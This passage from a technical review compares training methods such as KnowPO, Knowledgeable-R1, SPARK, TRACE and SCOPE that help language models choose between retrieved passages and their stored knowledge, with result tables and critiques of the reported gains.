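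The training data comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose human annotators marked which passages can answer each question. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's stored answer and found one that conflicted with it, either the reference answer or a plausible false one written by GPT-4. They then assembled four passages in random order:

- For a conflict, one passage contains the conflicting answer, another covers the same topic without answering the question, and two cover other topics.
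- For an irrelevant context, two passages cover a related topic and two cover unrelated ones, and none answers the question.

For contextual ignorance, the rejected answers are those the model gives without passages. For contextual overinclusion, they are plausible wrong answers that GPT-4 picks from the text. Yan and Ling cite KnowPO as an example of pairs that present an answer from memory as though the model had given it with passages.

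The model is fine-tuned on the preferred answers and then trained with DPO. DPO can teach a model to favor longer responses, so Zhang and colleagues balanced the pairs by rewriting all answers in a standard format of similar length. Each answer also states whether the passages helped, for example by beginning "Supplemental knowledge does not answer this question". Without this rewriting, Baichuan2 7B used the conflicting answer in 54.5% of relevant contexts instead of 80.6%, because it favored its longer stored answers.

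They also used about equal numbers of pairs that discourage ignoring a relevant passage and pairs that discourage using an irrelevant one. They tried ratios of the first kind to the second from 0.2 to 5. More pairs of the first kind made the model use its passages more and resist noise less, and more of the second kind did the opposite.

### KnowPO's results

Each cell of the table gives two percentages. The first is how often the model gave the conflicting answer when a passage contained it. The second is how often it gave its stored answer when all the passages were irrelevant. KAFT is an earlier fine-tuning method, and KNOT is another question set with counterfactual passages.

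| Model and test | Before training | KAFT | KnowPO without DPO | KnowPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 7B, SQuAD 2.0 | 43.5 / 9.8 | 58.8 / 21.4 | 71.1 / 36.5 | 80.6 / 38.8 |
| Baichuan2 7B, RGB | 65.0 / 24.0 | 75.0 / 27.0 | 89.5 / 31.0 | 93.5 / 37.0 |
| Baichuan2 7B, KNOT | 26.4 / 7.7 | 54.5 / 17.9 | 64.5 / 36.5 | 70.0 / 39.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, SQuAD 2.0 | 52.7 / 12.0 | 65.7 / 34.3 | 76.0 / 42.9 | 76.1 / 44.6 |
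| Llama 2 13B, RGB | 69.0 / 25.0 | 73.5 / 29.5 | 80.0 / 35.0 | 83.5 / 37.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, KNOT | 49.7 / 21.7 | 62.2 / 24.5 | 70.3 / 36.2 | 77.0 / 38.3 |

Both numbers rose in every test, so training a model to use relevant passages need not make it more easily distracted by irrelevant ones. But even after training, the models gave their stored answer less than half the time when the passages were useless.

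According to the paper's summary, KnowPO beats earlier methods by "over 37%". That figure is its relative gain over KAFT in using relevant passages, for Baichuan2 on SQuAD 2.0 (80.6 against 58.8). In the other five tests of this measure, KnowPO's relative gain over the best earlier method was between 14% and 28%. Its gains in resisting noise were mostly larger, from 27% to 122%.

Fine-tuning on the same data produced most of the improvement. DPO added an average of 4.9 points to the first measure, out of a total gain of 29.1. But DPO's share depends on which stage is counted first. DPO alone did about as well as fine-tuning alone, so the model seems to learn much the same thing from both.

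KnowPO also improved results on 4,000 Chinese medical questions outside its training data. Baichuan2's use of relevant passages rose from 58.7% to 96.2%, and its resistance to irrelevant ones rose from 10.7% to 24.1%. Zhang and colleagues note that these passages were easier than real search results. They also checked whether the false answers in the training data had entered the models' stored knowledge. Without passages, the trained models gave those answers less than 5% of the time.

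After training, the models were more likely to give up answers they had been confident in. Baichuan2 was still less likely to follow a passage when it was more confident in its stored answer, but the effect was much weaker. This helps when the passage is an accurate update, but it removes some of the protection against false passages that Wu and colleagues saw in models that were confident in their answers.

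These tests all used text. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted their stored knowledge, either as text or as an image of the same text. Many models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, followed the image more readily. Most of the remedies the researchers tried, including DPO, did little to make the models consistent across the two formats, though ordinary fine-tuning had moderate success. Training on text conflicts may therefore not fully carry over to scanned documents and screenshots.

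### The need for reference answers

Unlike SSFO, RPO and KnowPO need correct answers to build their training data. RPO uses them to select questions and label the pairs. KnowPO uses them to find the passage that answers each question and to create false versions of that passage, even though its labels do not depend on whether an answer is true.

Public question sets come with reference answers, but a company training on its own documents would have to write them. Reference answers also go out of date. Natural Questions dates from 2019, so its answers to questions about current officeholders may now be wrong. If a model has newer knowledge and the search returns an old Wikipedia page, RPO would mark the model's correct answer as wrong and the outdated one as right, which would train the model to follow the old page. Removing questions whose answers change would avoid this error, but it would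 also remove many of the questions for which people most need retrieval.

Neither method needs reference answers once training is over. At that point the model has to judge from the passages and its own knowledge.

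## Reinforcement learning that lets a model overrule a wrong passage

RPO labels its preference pairs before preference training starts, so the model learns from a fixed list of its own earlier answers. Reinforcement learning with a scored reward instead gives each answer the model writes during training a point if it matches the reference answer. When the passage is wrong, the model can get the point by answering from stored knowledge but not by copying the passage. When the passage is right and the model's memory is outdated, the reverse is true. Developers still need reference answers, but they don't have to prepare responses or label which source to prefer.

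The drawback is that the model has to write a good answer before the reward can reinforce it. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response copies a false passage, every reward is 0, so every advantage is also 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

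This is likely whenever a model almost always copies the passage's answer. If it gives its stored answer 1% of the time with the passage in the prompt, a group of 32 responses has about a 27% chance of containing the stored answer at least once. If the stored answer has a log-probability of −9, as in the earlier DPO example, the chance is about 0.4%.

### Knowledgeable-R1: answers borrowed from another prompt

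*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents a method called Knowledgeable-R1 that gets around this problem through joint sampling:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the question alone.
2. It writes 16 more with the passages in the prompt.
3. The training program takes the answers from step 1 and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each of them with the passages in the prompt.

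Step 3 produces no new text. It lets the model learn from a stored answer that it would almost never have written if it could see the passages, along with the reasoning that led to that answer. Because the model wrote that reasoning without seeing the passages, the method mainly rewards answering as if they were absent, rather than examining them and finding the error.

The advantage of an answer with reward $R$ is

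$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

where the reward is based on whether the answer is correct. A local advantage compares an answer only with others of its own kind. A global advantage compares the answers from step 2 with the borrowed answers from step 3 in a single pool, so that the two sources compete under the same prompt. Answers to the question alone get a local advantage, which trains recall. Borrowed answers get a global one. Answers written with the passages get both added together, because the researchers want the passages to have an edge when both sources are right.

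In an example with invented rewards, a model is asked who is president of Peru in late summer 2026. It has Fujimori in its weights, but the retrieved profile is outdated and gives Jerí. The model writes four answers without the profile, three of them right, and four with it, all of which repeat "Jerí". With a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, the eight pooled rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484.

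| Answers | Reward | Local advantage | Global advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone: three "Fujimori" | 1 | +0.58 | – | +0.58 |
| Question alone: one wrong name | 0 | −1.73 | – | −1.73 |
| With the profile: four "Jerí" | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Borrowed: three "Fujimori" | 1 | – | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Borrowed: one wrong name | 0 | – | −0.77 | −0.77 × β |

Ordinary GRPO would use only the third row, and the advantages would all be 0. With the borrowed answers included, training makes "Jerí" less likely and "Fujimori" more likely when the profile is in the prompt.

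The multiplier β, which has nothing to do with the β in DPO, is the asymmetric part of the method. It shrinks the penalty on borrowed answers that do worse than average and leaves the reward for good ones alone. Most passages in ordinary training data help, so stored answers usually lose the comparison, and a full penalty each time would teach the model to stop using them. The program recalculates β as training proceeds:

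$$\beta = \frac{S_{\text{passage}} - S_{+}}{S_{-}}, \quad \text{limited to between 0.01 and 1}$$

$S_{\text{passage}}$ is the total advantage of the answers written with passages, and $S_{+}$ and $S_{-}$ are the totals of the borrowed answers' positive and negative advantages. For the Peruvian question alone, the formula gives (−3.10 − 3.87) / −0.77, or about 9, which the limit cuts to 1. If we add two questions on which the passage is right, all four stored answers are wrong and all four passage-based answers are correct, each question adds 4 to $S_{\text{passage}}$ and −4 to $S_{-}$. The result turns negative, so β drops to 0.01 and wrong stored answers are barely penalized.

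Something similar happened in the real training, where β fell from 0.23 to 0.01 by the eighth step on ConFiQA's MC task. Fixing β at 0.01 from the start gave nearly the same average score on that task (56.0 against 56.4) but a lower one on QA (52.8 against 54.9). Without any reduction in the penalty, the MC average was 48.1.

### The 22.89% gain

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. On ConFiQA, half of the training passages were true and half false. They counted how often each model gave the true answer, whereas Bi and colleagues had counted how often it gave the passage's answer. Their baselines included ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix and GRPO applied only to answers written with the passages. The table gives the percentage of true answers for Qwen2.5 7B.

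| Method | True passages: QA | MR | MC | False passages: QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no passages | 31.7 | 27.7 | 24.7 | 32.3 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Untrained, with passages | 74.4 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 22.0 | 24.9 | 21.1 |
| GRPO | 80.0 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 19.7 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 29.4 | 43.9 | 37.3 |

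The "+22.89%" in the paper's summary is the method's average lead over GRPO on false passages, in percentage points, for this model only. It covers only the questions the model had answered correctly without passages before training, about a quarter to a third of the total. This subset is a fair test of whether a model keeps its stored knowledge. Over all questions, the lead is 12.7 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lead is 10.4 points on the questions it had answered correctly before training and 8.2 points over all questions.

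Nearly all of Qwen's gain comes from the chained questions. On single-fact questions the model knew, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 66.0% and GRPO 62.5%. Over all single-fact questions with a false passage, the trained model scored 29.4%, still slightly below the 32.3% the untrained model scored with no passage.

On MR, the trained model did much better with a false passage than the untrained model did with no passage. Part of this gain comes from better recall, since training raised the score without passages from 25.9% to 36.7%. Each MR passage also contains only one false link, so the rest of it can still help.

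The summary also reports no loss when the passages are accurate, which is true compared with the untrained model but not with GRPO. Knowledgeable-R1 scored about two points lower than GRPO on two of the three tasks with Qwen, and with Llama it scored 4.3 points lower on MR and 2.6 lower on QA. Giving more weight to the answers written with passages closed the gap for Qwen on MC by raising its score from 75.5% to 78.0%, but its score with false passages fell from 37.3% to 32.7%. Developers can therefore adjust this weight to choose how much accuracy with good passages to give up for resistance to bad ones.

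How much resistance the model learned also depended on how often it met false passages in training. These are Qwen's scores on MR questions with false passages:

| False passages in training | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 25% | 20.0 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 26.9 | 43.9 |

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* presents the first row as proof that the model learns a decision rule and not just how often passages are wrong. The evidence for this is thin, because with 1% false passages the trained model was less than four points better than the untrained one, and most of its resistance appeared only when false passages became common.

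### SPARK: a gate on each layer

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, also use GRPO and a reward for correct answers, but they train almost none of the model. They freeze its weights and add a small gate to the feed-forward network in every layer, the block that ParamMute switched off in eight layers. ParamMute uses the same setting for every input. A SPARK gate computes a new value for each token:

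$$\alpha = 2\,\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the text at that point, and the gate learns $w$ and $b$. The model multiplies the block's output by $\alpha$, so values below 1 weaken the contribution of stored knowledge and values above 1, up to 2, strengthen it. All gates start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gates add about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.0016% of the model's size.

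Each response can earn one point for its format and one for exactly matching the reference answer. Li and colleagues call the second point a faithfulness reward, but it rewards correctness, because the reference is the passage's answer when the passage is right and the model's own correct answer when the passage is misleading.

To build the training data, they identified the model's stored answers with the same five-answer check as ParamMute. If the stored answer was wrong, they supplied a passage containing the right one. If it was right, they supplied a retrieved passage on a similar topic that did not contain the answer. They trained Qwen3 8B on 7,216 questions with wrong stored answers and 7,049 with right ones.

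On questions where Qwen3 8B's memory was right and the passage was wrong, its average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose from 40.5 to 52.0 across six question sets. Where the memory was wrong and the passage was right, the average stayed at 66.1. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.1 points.

This model improved only slightly on ordinary question answering, from 75.1 to 75.9. Qwen3 1.7B, a smaller model, improved much more, from 56.0 to 67.0. But on the three sets where Li and colleagues tried rewarding only the format, this produced more than half of Qwen3 1.7B's gain, which suggests that much of its trouble was with presenting answers properly.

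The gates don't switch cleanly between sources, though they seem to carry some information, not fully reliable, about which source is right. A simple classifier that saw only Qwen3 8B's gate values could partly tell the two kinds of conflict apart, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gates also moved furthest from 1 in layers with many neurons that respond differently to the two kinds.

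### TRACE: learning from a debate

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which uses supervised fine-tuning for the same goal. For each training question, the model first answers without passages. Then, with the passages available, it proposes answers in a debate of at most five rounds, while a stronger model (Qwen3 32B) criticizes them and a third model decides when to stop. The researchers use the debate only to build the training data, so the finished model answers in one pass.

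Huang and colleagues label each question by the source that supports the reference answer: internal, external or both. They drop questions neither source can answer. They also sort the answers proposed in the debate into right and wrong, and keep up to two wrong answers per debate.

TRACE trains on right answers in the usual way, by making them more likely. For each token of a wrong answer, it adds an unlikelihood penalty of $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is 2.30 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1. TRACE does not use preference training, even though its right and wrong answers resemble preference pairs, because the loss never compares them with each other or with a reference model.

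After training on conflicts, models sometimes ended their answers too soon, writing "First" when the answer was "First Lady of the United States". TRACE's loss therefore also puts more weight on the later words of an answer and penalizes ending it early.

The table compares TRACE with Knowledgeable-R1 on the same ConFiQA tests, as the percentage of true answers averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | Passages | Knowledgeable-R1 | TRACE |
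|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | True | 77.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | False | 36.9 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True | 78.0 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False | 47.0 | 46.2 |

TRACE's clearest advantage is with accurate passages. The baseline scores exactly match those published with Knowledgeable-R1, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them. Differences in training data or setup could therefore explain part of the gap between TRACE and the baselines.

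The debate also contributed less than the method's name suggests. Removing it lowered Qwen's average over all six tests from 65.5 to 62.8, while removing the rules against incomplete answers lowered it further, to 61.4. Exact-match scoring marks a truncated answer wrong even when the model has chosen the right source, so some of TRACE's gain has little to do with choosing between sources.

### Transparent Conflict Resolution: three signals

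Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), the method in *Seeing through the Conflict*, uses supervised training instead of a reward and does not change the language model's weights. It trains two encoders, networks that turn text into vectors, on Wikidata facts that GPT-4o has paraphrased, contradicted or replaced with unrelated statements. One encoder learns to place a fact close to both its paraphrases and its contradictions, so it measures whether two texts share a topic. The other places a fact close only to its paraphrases, so it measures whether two texts agree.

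When a question arrives, TCR works in three steps:

1. It compares the question with the passage using both encoders. A high topic score and a low agreement score suggest a conflict.
2. It estimates whether the model can answer the question without help.
3. A small network turns the three scores into vectors and adds them to the front of the prompt, along with 20 trainable ones. The model has learned to adjust its answer to these.

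TCR's agreement score has a weakness: it compares the passage with the question, not with the model's stored answer, and a question such as "Who is the President of Peru?" makes no claim that a passage could contradict. Only the second step uses what the model knows. In the tests, models replaced their stored answer with the passage's about 42% of the time when the second step's score was below 0.3 and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. This protects a correct memory, but a model confident that the answer is Boluarte would probably keep that outdated answer too.

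The reported results for TCR contradict each other. According to the summary, TCR cut the rate at which misleading passages override correct knowledge by 29.3 points. In the results, that rate rises, from 19.5 to 61.9 for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA questions, although the column heading marks lower values as better. The researchers may have measured resistance to misleading passages and mislabeled it, but the increases over plain prompting range from 37 to 43 points, which doesn't match the claimed 29.3 either.

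### What counts as a wrong passage

A model's success at overruling a passage depends on what is wrong with it, and the four methods use different material.

| Method | Type of training | Wrong material in training | Wrong passages in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable-R1 | Reinforcement learning | Descriptions with swapped names, from ConFiQA | The same kind, on test questions |
| SPARK | Reinforcement learning, gates only | Retrieved passages on a similar topic that lack the model's correct answer | Passages chosen by the same procedure |
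| TRACE | Supervised | Misleading or irrelevant passages | Descriptions with swapped names, from ConFiQA |
| TCR | Supervised | Statements that contradict Wikidata facts | Conflicting or irrelevant passages paired with quiz and PopQA questions |

SPARK's wrong passages often make no false claim about the question. In one published example, the question is which Old Trafford club Joe Ford played for, but the passage describes another footballer, Peter Ford. In another, the question is who won Mexico's 2000 presidential election. The supposedly wrong passage discusses Fox's blocked reforms and that year's peaceful transfer of power, which points to the right answer, Vicente Fox. The passage presumably passed the filter because it didn't include his full name. A model that does well on these questions has learned to ignore unhelpful text, which is easier than rejecting a clear false statement.

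Knowledgeable-R1 was trained and tested on passages containing clear false statements, but researchers produced both sets of passages by the same editing process. Swapping names can leave clues, like the praise for "Williams' music" in a passage that credits another composer, and a model could learn to spot these instead of judging the claim. The researchers also tested it on two question sets it had not trained on, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, but these mix useful passages with distracting ones, which are a different problem from false ones. With Qwen2.5 7B, it beat GRPO on both sets, though by only 0.3 points on MuSiQue. With Llama, it lost to GRPO on MuSiQue.

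Li and colleagues trained their own version of Knowledgeable-R1 as a baseline. It raised Qwen3 8B's average score on SPARK's wrong passages only from 40.5 to 41.3. The method may not carry over to this other kind of wrong passage, or their version may have been too limited because it trained only a small set of added weights.

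## The case for balanced training on helpful, misleading and irrelevant passages

A model that ignores every passage would look perfectly robust on a test made only of misleading passages, but it would be useless for retrieval. Training only on misleading passages can likewise teach a model to ignore all context. Supporters of balanced training therefore want helpful, misleading and irrelevant passages in both the training data and the tests. KnowPO applies this idea to relevant and irrelevant passages by using an equal mix of pairs.

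Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, call the goal selective trust, meaning that a model uses helpful context and disregards wrong or irrelevant context. They built a benchmark, MIST, to measure it and a training method, SCOPE, to teach it.

### MIST: one question in four contexts

MIST contains 1,000 questions. Sun and colleagues adapted 800 from existing sets on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and their annotators wrote the other 200. Each question appears four times, and only the added context changes. In one question, a shop sells an 8-pack for $14, a 3-pack for $6 and a 24-pack for $36, and the model must find the lowest price per unit. The answer is the 24-pack, at $1.50 per unit.

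| Condition | Added context |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Misleading | A solutions PDF marks the 3-pack |
| Correct | A solutions PDF marks the 24-pack |
| Irrelevant | The handout is a draft, and this entry is missing |

The main measure is SC2W, the signal-induced correct-to-wrong rate. It is the share of questions a model gets right in the clean version but wrong once the misleading context appears:

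$$\text{SC2W} = \frac{\text{right when clean, wrong with misleading context}}{\text{right when clean}}$$

Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 clean questions right. With misleading context, it gets 2 of those 8 wrong but gets one of the other two right. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 70%, while its SC2W is 2/8, or 25%. In the real test, the small open model Qwen3 4B answered 945 clean questions correctly and got 331 of those wrong with misleading context, an SC2W of 35.0%.

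Most of the large commercial models did better, though ByteDance's Seed 1.8 did worse. All of them lost some correct answers. The table gives SC2W and the accuracy in each condition, in percent.

| Model | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 86.1 | 98.5 | 96.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 84.7 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 84.5 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 12.9 |
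| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 24.6 |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3 | 56.7 | 98.1 | 93.7 | 39.7 |

A model's accuracy on the questions is a poor predictor of how well it resists a wrong hint. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were almost equally accurate without hints, but Opus 4.7 gave up correct answers twice as often when given a wrong hint.

The apparent source of the hint also mattered. GPT-5.5 never gave up a correct answer because a user believed something else, but it did so 25.5% of the time when the wrong claim appeared as a sentence from a retrieved document, its highest rate for any source. Each question has only one misleading context, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Sun and colleagues caution that these rates measure susceptibility, not how often models go wrong in real use.

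### SCOPE: one pair under four prompts

SCOPE changes the training data and leaves the DPO loss as it is. Sun and colleagues build the data as follows:

1. They run the model on 5,000 training questions that do not appear in MIST.
2. When misleading context leads the model to a wrong answer, they keep its full response as the rejected one.
3. The preferred response is normally the model's own correct response to the clean question. If it has none, they show it the misleading prompt with a private diagnostic note added, and keep the result only if it is correct and does not mention the note.
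4. They copy the pair four times, once under each version of the prompt.

The loss gives the four versions equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCOPE}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{misleading}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{irrelevant}}\right)$$

For the shop question, the preferred response compares the unit prices and picks the 24-pack, and the rejected one picks the 3-pack. DPO trains the model to prefer the first response whether the solutions PDF marks the wrong pack, the right pack or no pack. Qwen3 4B produced 1,393 such pairs, and Llama 3.2 3B produced 2,360. The private note was needed for 887 of Llama's preferred responses.

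Sun and colleagues compared SCOPE with DPO trained only on the misleading prompts, ordinary fine-tuning on SCOPE's prompts and preferred responses, and a prompt warning that the context may be unreliable.

| Model and method | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 4B** | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
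| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| DPO, misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| DPO, misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
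| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

The clearest evidence for balanced training comes from Llama 3.2 3B. DPO on misleading prompts alone cut its accuracy with correct context from 78.5% to 56.4%, while SCOPE raised it to 80.0%. If Llama had only ignored its context, it would have scored roughly 71%, about the same as with no context. The lower score suggests that it had learned to contradict its context. Qwen lost only 2.7 points under the same training, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

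SCOPE's lead in resistance is small. On Qwen, its SC2W of 16.3% is within the margin of error of the 17.4% from ordinary fine-tuning, and the prompt warning reached 18.3% with no training. On Llama, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than SCOPE. Sun and colleagues write that SCOPE roughly halves SC2W on both models, but for Llama the reduction is about a third.

SCOPE preserved the other abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning, which lowered Llama's accuracy with correct context by 5 points despite using the same balanced prompts. The contrast with rejected responses therefore seems to help too.

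Experiments on Qwen also tested balance separately from matching, which means keeping the question and responses the same across conditions. Removing the clean, correct-context or irrelevant-context pairs lowered accuracy by one to two points in each of those three conditions and barely changed SC2W. Replacing the matched pairs with unmatched or random ones raised SC2W to 23.6%. Matching mattered more than including every condition for resisting misleading context.

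### Questions that need no passage

Every MIST question must be answerable without added context, and the annotators rejected questions about facts that change over time, such as who is president of Peru. MIST therefore cannot be used to test whether a model accepts a retrieved fact it did not already know, and supplying such facts is a main reason to use retrieval.

This also weakens MIST as a test for blanket distrust. If a program deleted the added context from every prompt, Qwen3 4B would score its clean accuracy of 94.5% in all four conditions, with an SC2W of zero. Its average would beat SCOPE's 92.0%. The only sign of the problem would be a 3.6-point drop in the correct-context condition. Llama would drop 9 points there, because it gets more of the clean questions wrong and so can gain more from a correct hint.

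SCOPE's training pairs have a similar gap. Most of the preferred responses come from the clean prompt, so a model can fit those pairs in every condition without reading the context. But the pairs also penalize contradicting a helpful context, which may be why SCOPE avoided the collapse seen in Llama. The trained Llama still used context, scoring 8 points higher with correct context than with none, compared with 9 points before training.

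### Irrelevant passages

An irrelevant passage can mislead a model that doesn't recognize it as irrelevant. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) sets two requirements for a retrieval-robust model: relevant passages should improve its answers, and irrelevant ones should not make them worse. Llama 2 13B failed the second requirement. For example, it correctly named Steve Burton as the actor who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital* when it had no passage, but answered incorrectly when given one about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a different character.

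Across five question sets, random passages lowered the model's scores by more than 10 points on average. Even Google's top result lowered scores on two of the sets, which ask questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros.

Yoran and colleagues first filtered passages with a small separate model that checked whether they supported the answer. If they did not, the system used an answer generated without retrieval. This kept passages from making answers worse, but it also threw out many useful ones.

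They then fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on as few as 1,000 questions with their correct answers, without preference pairs. Each training passage was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for another question. Compared with a model trained only on top results, the model trained on this mixture scored 0.2 points higher when tested with top results and 3.2 points higher when tested with random passages. Training on useless passages therefore did not hurt performance when the search worked well. With random passages, the model trained on the mixture did about as well as one trained and tested without passages.

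Models can dismiss random passages fairly easily, but low-ranked search results can mislead them more. Yoran and colleagues examined wrong answers on Natural Questions and found that 77% of those given with low-ranked passages named something from the passage, compared with 37% of those given with random passages.

Teaching a model to answer despite a useless passage makes sense only if the model has stored the answer. Otherwise it learns to guess. To limit this, Yoran and colleagues dropped single-fact questions that GPT-3 could not answer. But GPT-3 is more than ten times larger than the model they trained and may have stored facts that the smaller model lacks.

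### Trust-Align: declining when the evidence is missing

A model can also decline to answer when its passages don't help. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) used DPO to teach this with a method called Trust-Align. If the retrieved documents support at least part of the reference answer, the preferred response gives the supported claims with citations; otherwise it is a refusal.

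If someone asks who is president of Peru in late summer 2026 and the search returns only an article about Peruvian football, a model trained with Yoran and colleagues' approach should answer from memory, giving "Fujimori" if its knowledge is current and "Boluarte" if it is not. Trust-Align, developed by Song and colleagues, trains the model to decline in both cases, which avoids the outdated answer but also withholds the correct one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that many applications expect a model to use its own knowledge, but say they chose to study the stricter case, in which every claim must come from the documents.

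They started with about 10,000 questions and combined them with relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 prompts. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B answered these and made errors of five kinds in roughly 40,000 responses:

- answering when the documents lack the answer
- refusing when they contain it
- leaving out or misstating expected claims
- adding redundant citations
- citing documents that do not support the statement

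The researchers ranked the flawed responses by severity and kept the worst half as rejected responses, which left about 19,000 pairs.

Trust-Score averages three scores, which measure how well a model decides when to answer, how often its claims are correct and supported by the documents, and how good its citations are. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions that GenDiE also used, Llama 3 8B scored 65.5, 53.9 and 88.3 after training with DPO, for a Trust-Score of 69.2. FRONT, an earlier method for improving citations, reached 56.7. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 66.5, so DPO added a fairly small part of the gain.

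Without unanswerable questions in its training data, the model answered every ASQA question, although the documents contained an answer for only 610 of 948. Its score for deciding when to answer fell to 39.2, which is what any model that never refuses would get. This score averages the F1 for answerable questions, which is 78.3 (100% recall and 64.3% precision), and the F1 for refusals, which is 0.

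With the unanswerable questions included, the model answered 56.4% of the questions. Since 64.3% had an answer, it must have refused some answerable questions. The untrained model, prompted with two examples, did far worse, answering only 1.5%.

### PairContext: keeping the question fixed

If the unanswerable training examples look different from the answerable ones, a model can learn when to decline from that difference, without learning to judge its evidence. Zhang and colleagues designed the PFaithBench test and the PairContext training data to rule this out. They scored 39 models on PFaithBench, which contains 3,344 pairs of passages. In each pair, only one passage contains the answer.

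One question is when Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The sufficient passage contains the phrase "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient one is identical except that it omits "in Massachusetts in 1852". A model passes if it answers "1852" with the first passage and declines to answer with the second. If it answers "1852" both times, it fails, even though the answer is true. Zhang and colleagues call this internal knowledge leakage and found it in every model they tested.

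Reasoning before answering often made models less likely to decline. Qwen3.6 27B answered 27.9% of questions whose passages were insufficient when it responded directly and 56.6% when it reasoned first. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning often counts a refusal as a wrong answer, which encourages models to guess.

For training, they used GRPO with the following rewards:

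| Passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

PairContext supplies both a sufficient and an insufficient passage for every training question. To test whether this pairing matters, Zhang and colleagues also trained models on mismatched data. In one version, all the sufficient passages came with questions that require several facts, and all the insufficient ones with single-fact questions. The other version reversed this. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's error rates in percent.

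| Training data | Several facts: answers without evidence | Several facts: declines despite evidence | Single fact: answers without evidence | Single fact: declines despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient passages only for several-fact questions | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Sufficient passages only for single-fact questions | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
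| PairContext | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

With mismatched data, the model learned to answer the type of question that had come with sufficient passages in training and to decline the other type, largely regardless of what the passage contained. On a test using only single-fact questions with insufficient passages, the first mismatched model would have looked excellent, with an error rate of 1.4%. Qwen3 4B showed the same pattern less strongly.

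PairContext covers helpful and insufficient passages but contains no deliberately misleading ones. In PFaithBench, a false passage that states an answer counts as sufficient, and so would a poisoned document written to answer the question. On questions with counterfactual passages from ConFiQA, PairContext raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's false answer from 29.6% to 47.0%, which counts as an improvement on the benchmark.

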